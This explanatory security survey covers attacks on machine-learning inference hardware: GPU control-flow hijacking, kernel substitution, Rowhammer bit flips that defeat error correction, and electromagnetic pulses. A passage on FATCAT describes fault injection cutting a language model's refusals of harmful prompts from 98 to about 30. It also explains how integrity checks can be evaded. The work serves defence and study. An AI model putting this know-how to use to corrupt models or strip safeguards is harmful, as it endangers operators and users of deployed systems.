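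NVIDIA's WarpGuard records one path per warp. The tool inserts a short routine at the start of each basic block, a stretch of code that runs from beginning to end without a jump. When a warp enters the block, its lowest-numbered active thread writes a 16-byte record of the block, the warp and the active threads, while the other threads skip the routine. Recording once per warp produces up to 32 times less data than recording every thread.

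If the threads diverge, the hardware runs each group in turn, so one thread from each group makes a record. The verifier follows each group separately, so the normal paths of other groups don't hide a bad jump. Each pair of consecutive blocks must be connected in the kernel's control-flow graph, except where groups split and rejoin, which requires special handling.

### Connecting each launch to the code that requested it

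Even if a kernel follows a correct path, the host may have launched the wrong kernel, so NVIDIA's WarpGuard keeps a separate record of every launch. The record contains the call site (the place in the host program that requested the launch), a hash of the kernel's code (a short value that normally changes if the code does), the number and size of the thread blocks, and a counter that links the launch to its GPU path. For each call site, a policy lists the permitted hashes and launch settings.

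Lindenmeier and colleagues designed the system to detect five classes of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|---|
| CPU hijacking | the path of the host program | CPU path with the host's graph |
| GPU hijacking | the path of a kernel | GPU path with the kernel's graph |
| Kernel manipulation | a kernel's code, before the GPU receives it | hash with the known kernels |
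| Kernel substitution | which genuine kernel runs | hash with the policy for that call site |
| Launch tampering | the number or size of thread blocks | launch settings with the same policy |

An attacker who tampers with how a GPU program is launched can change its answer without changing any code. In NVIDIA's teaching example, adding 1,000 pairs of numbers takes four blocks of 256 threads. If the attacker reduces the number of blocks to three, the last 232 pairs are never added, even though every thread that runs follows a permitted path.

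Kernel substitution is the attack most specific to models. The robot in the paper carries several models, such as one that detects obstacles and one that helps with navigation, and chooses one according to its task. An attacker who can change the host's memory might make the robot launch a different model instead of the obstacle detector. If that model reports "no obstacle" for most images, the robot could drive into something, even though all the kernels are genuine and each follows its own control-flow graph. The call-site policy is meant to detect the mismatch between the call site and the kernel launched there.

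The launch record identifies a model only by its code, because it contains neither the weights nor the kernel arguments that point to them. Two image classifiers with the same architecture but different training can use identical kernels and launch settings, so an attacker can redirect the pointer from one set of weights to the other without changing the record. Adding the weights' address to the record would reveal a changed pointer, but not weights modified in place.

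### What the prototype does so far

The prototype automatically checks only the paths of GPU kernels. It collects CPU paths, but Lindenmeier and colleagues leave verifying them to existing tools. The prototype also doesn't come with launch policies. To detect a substituted model or a tampered launch, a person has to compare the verifier's printed list of launches with what the program should have done.

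GPU hijacking is the only one of the five classes that the team tested. They reproduced the attack by Guo and colleagues, in which an overflow makes one function return into another that should never run, and the verifier caught the forbidden jump. They had to add a call to the second function, which never executes, so that their tool would include that function in its recording. An attack that reuses code outside the kernel's known functions, such as the driver library fragments that earlier studies found, might leave no record.

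The prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that offers little resistance to deliberate forgery, so a real system would need a cryptographic hash. The description of what the hash covers is also inconsistent, since one passage lists the position and operation code of each instruction and another lists every byte. If the hash covers only positions and operation codes, an attacker could change a constant inside an instruction without changing the hash.

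The team ran eight models with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for fast inference, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Recording every basic block made the models run 15.5 to 120 times slower. With recording on, ResNet-50 classified 20.5 images per second, while YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, processed 0.22, or one image every four and a half seconds. YOLOv3-Tiny produced about 1.2 million 16-byte records per kernel launch, or roughly 19 megabytes.

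A lighter setting records only the start of each function and made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. With it, ResNet-50 processed 82.1 images per second. But this setting works only if attacks show up at function boundaries. Return-oriented programming often uses fragments from the middle or end of a function, so execution might never pass a recording point.

As with Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard, most of the slowdown came from the tools that insert the code. NVBit alone slowed small test programs by a factor of up to about five, even when the inserted code did nothing. On CPUs, tracing hardware can record jumps with an overhead below 5%, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for its GPUs. Lindenmeier and colleagues propose that future GPUs include one.

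Dedicated hardware could also protect the records. They are stored in a buffer that GPU code can write to, so an attacker who controls a kernel could erase evidence before the host collects it. Sending the records more often gives the attacker less time to do this but adds overhead. The system also cannot reliably handle kernels that PyTorch or TensorFlow generates at run time, because the verifier needs their control-flow graphs in advance.

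### Why neither system sees a changed weight

An image that overflows directly into the weights is a data-only attack on a GPU too. It doesn't change the classification kernel's launch or execution path, so neither WarpGuard system can detect it, even with complete coverage.

| Tampering | Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard | NVIDIA's WarpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| An overflow writes directly over the weights | not detected | not detected |
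| A hijacked kernel reuses existing code to change the weights | stopped, if the hijacked jump is protected | reported, if the records show the wrong path |
| A hijacked kernel runs the attacker's own code | stopped, if the hijacked jump is protected | outside its scope |
| The host launches another model's kernel | outside its scope | reported, if the policy forbids it |
| The usual kernel receives a pointer to other weights | not detected | not detected |

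Guo and colleagues diverted a kernel to change a model's weights. Blocking such an attack is more useful than reporting it, because after an alarm from NVIDIA's WarpGuard, the operator would still have to reload the model and treat any answers sent since the attack as suspect.

Lindenmeier and colleagues leave data-only attacks inside the GPU out of scope and write that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown them to be practical. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), published a month earlier, provides some evidence that they are. It studies GPU instructions that combine the results of many threads into a single decision. For example, each thread of a warp might check one record, and the warp accepts the batch only if every check passes. Programs often keep a list in memory of which threads to count. If an attacker changes that list to leave out the one thread whose check fails,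 the warp accepts the batch.

The kernel executes the same instructions in the same places, and the altered list contains only valid thread numbers. Santos-Grueiro built 102 cases of this kind, and the corrupted data caused a wrong result in all of them. Most of the cases changed the data directly, but a further 55 runs used a buffer overflow on the GPU, and these also all succeeded. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, the debugging suite that includes memcheck, reported no errors in 21 checks on a sample of the cases.

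One test resembled the part of a search system where a kernel decides whether to admit a candidate document. The unprotected kernel accepted 12 of 16 invalid requests. All the test programs were small and written for the study, so the results show that such attacks work, but not that they are common in deployed software.

The remedy in that paper is for the kernel to compute which threads should count, or check the stored list against a trusted source, just before the vote. This had almost no measurable effect on running time with a simple rule, but a long validation increased it by up to 228%. The same remedy does not work for weights, because a kernel cannot compute during inference what a weight should be. It has to use the value in memory, unless the server has kept that memory read-only or compares it with a trusted copy.

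## Bit flips in memory, which no access check sees

Software fault isolation, control-flow integrity and data-flow integrity all assume that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. Rowhammer breaks that assumption because an attacker who repeatedly accesses their own memory can flip a bit in someone else's without any instruction writing to it.

In the data-flow integrity example, the weight loader is writer 2 and stores 0.31. A bit flip changes the value, but the table still lists 2 as the last writer, so the check passes. Address masking doesn't help either, because the attacker accesses only addresses inside their own region. Read-only pages block only writes that go through the page table, and a bit flip doesn't go through it.

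### How hammering flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The cells leak charge, so the memory controller regularly refreshes every row. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, which makes the neighbouring rows leak a little more. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value.

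Lin and colleagues ran their 2025 GPUHammer experiments on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The GPU refreshes all its memory rows every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row. The memory chips have a built-in defence called target row refresh, which tracks the most frequently activated rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers exceed that limit by also activating decoy rows.

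Attackers can't choose which cells are weak, so they have to search for weak cells in memory they control and then get the victim's data placed there. For that placement, GPUHammer depended on a popular memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately.

### What one bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign *s*, five hold the exponent *e* and ten hold the fraction *m*. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

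$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

For a weight of 0.5, *e* is 14 and *m* is 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of these five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. Other bits matter much less:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
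| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most weights are between −1 and 1, and flipping the top exponent bit of almost any weight in that range multiplies it by 65,536. One huge weight can dominate the sums it is used in.

Researchers first studied bit-flip attacks in simulation. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 study, *Terminal Brain Damage*, in which a single well-placed flip reduced accuracy by up to 99% and almost half of the weights were vulnerable. In 2020, the DeepHammer attack flipped weight bits in real CPU memory, but the attacker had to know all the victim's weights. Storing weights as small integers gives some protection, because flipping one bit can't change a small integer as much as it can change a floating-point number. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier attacks needed 2 to 23 times as many flips against such models.

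GPUHammer extended these attacks to a GPU. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks (sections of a memory chip) for about 30 hours each and found only eight flips. They used four of these against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit and two hit the fraction. The table shows one of each kind.

| Model | Accuracy before | After a top-exponent flip | After a fraction flip |
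|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which flipped a bit in a different, randomly chosen weight. But the average loss of accuracy was already over 99% after eight attempts. With 32-bit weights the attack failed, because none of the flips fell on the top exponent bit.

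The attacker was a co-tenant who took turns with the victim on the same GPU, which had error correction turned off. MIG partitioning prevents this version of the attack by keeping different customers' data out of the same memory bank.

### From weights to page tables

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. The tables are in the same memory chips as the GPU's other data. If a bit flips in a table entry for the attacker's own memory, that entry may point to a different page. If that page holds another page table, the attacker can edit it like ordinary data and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

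In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations. Nearly all the A6000 cards were vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in GPUHammer. Wan reports in *GeForge* that a single flip was enough to let an attacker read and write any GPU memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

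Both attacks also reached the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which host memory a device such as a GPU can access. *GPUBreach* took control of the host even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the GPU is allowed to write and that the driver trusts.

These attacks are a greater threat to a model than GPUHammer. An attacker who controls the page tables can set any weight to any value, so they could change the model subtly instead of wrecking it. The attacker can also bypass many of the defences described earlier, because page tables keep each program's GPU memory separate and contain the read-only bit that could protect weights after loading. Guardian's masks would still keep each address inside its partition, but a corrupted page table could map that address to another customer's memory.

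### Flips that error correction misses

All these attacks assumed that error correction was off. It is optional on GDDR6 cards, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as the main defence against Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that error correction is not enough on at least one card. Their attack directs more of its hammering at the rows beside the target and less at decoys. With error correction off, it caused about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation cards. The highest rate was about 500 times the one they list for GDDRHammer.

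The error correction on these cards appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip in a different bit, in which case the hardware wrongly changes that fourth bit and reports the error as corrected.

Across four banks on each card, Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. Such groups are rare. The A6000 had 53 groups with two flips among about 57,000 flips, so error correction would have repaired more than 99% of the flips. But an attacker with enough time needs only one group that error correction cannot repair.

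The team then hammered the A6000 with error correction enabled. They recorded 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. An uncorrectable error occurred roughly once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If a cloud provider took 0.3 hours to recover each time, the machine would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

Both kinds of error also let the researchers take control of the host. The silent corruption worked even with the IOMMU on. The GPU detected the double flips, but programs already running could continue for up to ten milliseconds and use the corrupted data, which was long enough to take over a host with its IOMMU off. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final attack took minutes.

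The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction enabled. The paper supports this only for the A6000, because the other three were rented from a provider that did not let customers enable it. Lin and colleagues did not use the attack to change a model's weights, although an attacker who controls the host could easily do so.

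### Affected hardware

| Memory | GPUs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere workstation cards | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | flips with error correction off; not tested with it on |
| GDDR6, Ampere workstation card | RTX A6000 | flips, and host takeover even with error correction on |
| GDDR6, consumer card | RTX 3060 | flips |
| GDDR6, laptop GPU | RTX 3080 | no flips in GPUHammer |
| GDDR6X and GDDR7 | various newer cards | no flips reported |
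| HBM2e, data-centre memory | A100 | no flips |

None of these studies produced a flip on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which run many large models. Lin and colleagues argue that one such GPU, the A100, would still be vulnerable to silent triple flips because it uses the same class of error correction.

HBM may still be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after around 20,000 activations, not many more than the A6000 needed. It also suggests that error correction inside the A100's memory chips may have hidden single flips. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which are used in data centres. An attack on HBM would probably need different hammering patterns, which researchers may yet find.

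### Electromagnetic pulses

An attacker with physical access can corrupt memory without running any code on the machine. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a small coil to send electromagnetic pulses into two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which corrupted data as it moved between the processor and its memory.

Jetson boards encrypt their memory in 16-byte blocks but do not check whether a block has changed. A fault in an encrypted block therefore turns all 16 bytes into random data when the processor decrypts it. This is especially harmful if the block contains a scale, a number by which the program multiplies a large group of compressed weights, because one wrong scale can effectively erase part of a layer.

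Horvath and colleagues tested whether this could remove a language model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 1B, one pulse during loading wiped part of a layer and reduced refusals from 98 out of 100 harmful prompts to between 23 and 35. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 47% to 46%. In Gemma 3 1B, a similar fault reduced refusals from 93 to 47 without lowering the MMLU score. Such damage would be much harder to notice than a fault that makes a classifier get everything wrong.

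The change lasted until the server reloaded the model. Horvath and colleagues note that vLLM and Ollama, another program for running language models, do not check the integrity of weights once they are in memory. The file on disk is unchanged, so checking its hash or signature again would find nothing wrong.

They also pulsed a board while it loaded the model that controls a robot arm, which corrupted the weights in 17% of 163 loads. About a third of the corrupted models planned large, erratic movements, and most of the others produced invalid numbers that a simple check could catch. In a separate experiment with pulses during operation, the arm lunged towards a person's hand.

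These attacks require someone to remove the heatsink or open the case, so they are poorly suited to a guarded data centre. A robot or other device in the field is more exposed. Most tests used laboratory equipment, but a set-up costing under $1,000 could also cause faults.

### Flipping bits in the model's code

Some developers compile a model into a standalone program whose machine code carries out each layer directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked this code instead of the weights. In 16 such programs for CPUs, made with the compilers TVM and Glow, they found an average of 16,599 bits per program that could ruin the model if flipped.

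On real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced the models' accuracy to that of random guessing. A single flip was enough in 71.1% of the attacks. The attacker needed to know the model's structure, which is often public, but not its weights. Storing the weights as small integers gave no protection, because the attack did not change the weights.

*BITSHIELD*, a later paper by the same group (Chen, Yuan and colleagues), shows how changing one bit can turn an instruction that copies a value into two instructions that end the function early. If this happens in the last layer, its output may remain all zeros, and the model then gives every image the same label.

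CFI would probably not detect the early return, because it goes to the correct caller and so matches the shadow stack. A label check inserted by a compiler would not run, because the original code had no return at that point and the compiler added no check there. Other flips change how many times a loop repeats or the arithmetic inside it, which need not involve a forbidden jump. CFI would also miss the altered cuBLAS branch in *GPUBreach*, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

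A flip could also send execution somewhere forbidden, and CFI might then stop the program. But the proof behind CFI holds only if an attacker cannot change the code, so CFI is not guaranteed to work here. The attacker could even flip a bit in the check itself. A record of every block of code that runs, like the one in NVIDIA's WarpGuard, might reveal the early return because the path through the function would be wrong, but it would not reveal a change to the arithmetic.

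### Error correction and refresh management

Despite GPUThor, turning on error correction is worthwhile. It repairs nearly all flips, stops the published versions of the earlier GPU attacks, and protects against accidental errors. In the GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. The check bytes take up about 6% of memory, or roughly three gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card.

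Error correction also gives operators a warning, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects and hammering makes that count rise sharply. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA advises operators to monitor these counts, keep the IOMMU on and restrict untrusted programs. However, the GPUThor team found that the counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors. An attacker who already knows where the useful flips are may also cause far fewer errors than one who is still searching.

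Stronger codes can correct several flips at once, but they need more memory and bandwidth. Refresh management is meant to prevent the flips instead. The memory controller counts how often it activates rows in each bank, and when the count reaches a limit, it must give the chip time to refresh threatened rows before it activates more. A newer method counts activations for each row separately, so it can identify the rows under attack more precisely.

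The GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management, but not every GPU necessarily uses it. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that CPU memory controllers for DDR5 don't use it, although the DDR5 standard includes it too. Lin and colleagues suggest that the use of refresh management in some GDDR6X chips may help explain why they found no bit flips there. According to The Next Web, the researchers say that a complete fix for GDDR6 cards requires new hardware.

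### Rechecking the weights

Because weights stay the same during inference, a server can check for changes by computing a checksum, a short number that depends on all the weights, and comparing it with a trusted value. Unlike the checks on instructions, this works no matter how the change happened, whether through a Rowhammer flip or an oversized image that overflowed into the model.

Horvath and colleagues recommend such checks but do not measure their cost. A rough estimate is possible, because the server has to read every weight once per check. For a model of size *S* and memory that supplies *B* bytes per second, one check takes at least

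$$t = \frac{S}{B}.$$

If the model occupies 14 gigabytes and the GPU can read 700 gigabytes per second, one check takes *t* = 0.02 seconds. If the server starts a check every *T* seconds and does no other work during the check, checking takes up *t*/*T* of its time. The next table also assumes that the server answers 50 requests per second.

| Time between checks | Share of GPU time | Answers at risk before detection, at most |
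|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0006% | about 180,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 10 seconds | 0.2% | about 500 |
| 1 second | 2% | about 50 |
| 0.1 seconds | 20% | about 5 |

A flip at a random time would affect about half as many answers on average. Checking once a minute adds almost no overhead, and checking every second adds less overhead than error correction does. These figures depend on the GPU computing the checksum as fast as it reads the weights, which is realistic for a simple checksum, but a cryptographic hash could take longer.

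The server could hold each answer until the next check has passed, so that no user receives an answer from an altered model. Checking every second would delay answers by up to about a second, which may be acceptable for a medical image but annoying in a conversation. If a language model reads all its weights for each new word, a separate check for each word would make it take about twice as long, because the weights would be read twice. Computing the checksum from the same reads that supply the weights to the model might avoid most of this extra time.

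The reference checksum has to be computed from uncorrupted weights. If a pulse corrupts the weights during loading and the server computes its first checksum afterwards, later checks will treat the corrupted weights as correct. Many servers also convert weights to a more compact format as they load them, so a checksum of the weights in memory will not match the file's published hash. The operator could convert the model once on a separate machine, record the checksum of the result, and check every later load against it.

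A checksum can't detect faults that leave the weights unchanged. In some of the *FATCAT* experiments, pulses corrupted data only while the model was processing a prompt, and the stored weights remained correct. Under these faults, Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe answers to 97% of the harmful prompts within 50 attempts each. Repeating a calculation and comparing the results could catch such faults, but doing this for the whole model would roughly double the computation.

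An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could also interfere with a check that runs on that GPU. Keeping the trusted checksum elsewhere prevents the attacker from replacing it, but the attacker could still tamper with the code that computes the new checksum.

### Protecting the check as well

BitShield addresses this last problem for compiled models on CPUs. A single bit flip can make a program skip a simple comparison of two checksums, so BitShield makes the model's protection depend on the checksum in two ways.

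BitShield makes the program compute a checksum of its own code before each layer and stop if the result is wrong. An attacker might disable this check with a well-placed bit flip, so BitShield adds a second one, which calculates how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the model's answer into a random guess. The program compares this value with the range it recorded on the training data, and treats a value far outside that range as a sign of tampering.

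The second check also depends on the code being intact. The compiler scrambles some numbers that this check needs, using the correct code checksum as the key. The running program unscrambles them with the checksum of its current code. If any code has changed, the numbers come out wrong and the check will probably raise an alarm. Skipping the calculation also produces a wrong result.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested this on ten image classifiers against simulated attackers who knew exactly how BitShield worked:

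| Attack | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| Flips in code | 100% |
| Flips in weights | 92.52% |
| All attacks | 97.51% |

The average slowdown was 2.47%, and the worst was 8.22%. In further tests on two of the models, BitShield raised no false alarms on normal test images, but it wrongly flagged up to 1.32% of images from unrelated datasets, so unusual inputs could cause false alarms in practice.

The success rates include the roughly one third of simulated attacks in which the attacker could not find suitable bits to flip and never began. Counting these cases is reasonable because BitShield makes that search harder, but it means the rates don't measure only detection. Weight attacks succeeded more often, 15.29% of the time, when the attacker avoided 90% of the weight bits that most affected the second check.

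A checksum over the weights would catch the weight flips that BitShield missed, as long as an attacker could not disable the checksum. BitShield has the advantage of protecting code and weights together, without having to read the whole model again.

Its results may not carry over to language models. Overhead was highest for the classifier with 1,000 possible labels instead of ten, because the second check works on the last layer. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words or word fragments, so the check could add considerably more overhead. The tests also ran only on CPUs, and a GPU version would have to protect code in NVIDIA's closed-source libraries as well as in the model itself.
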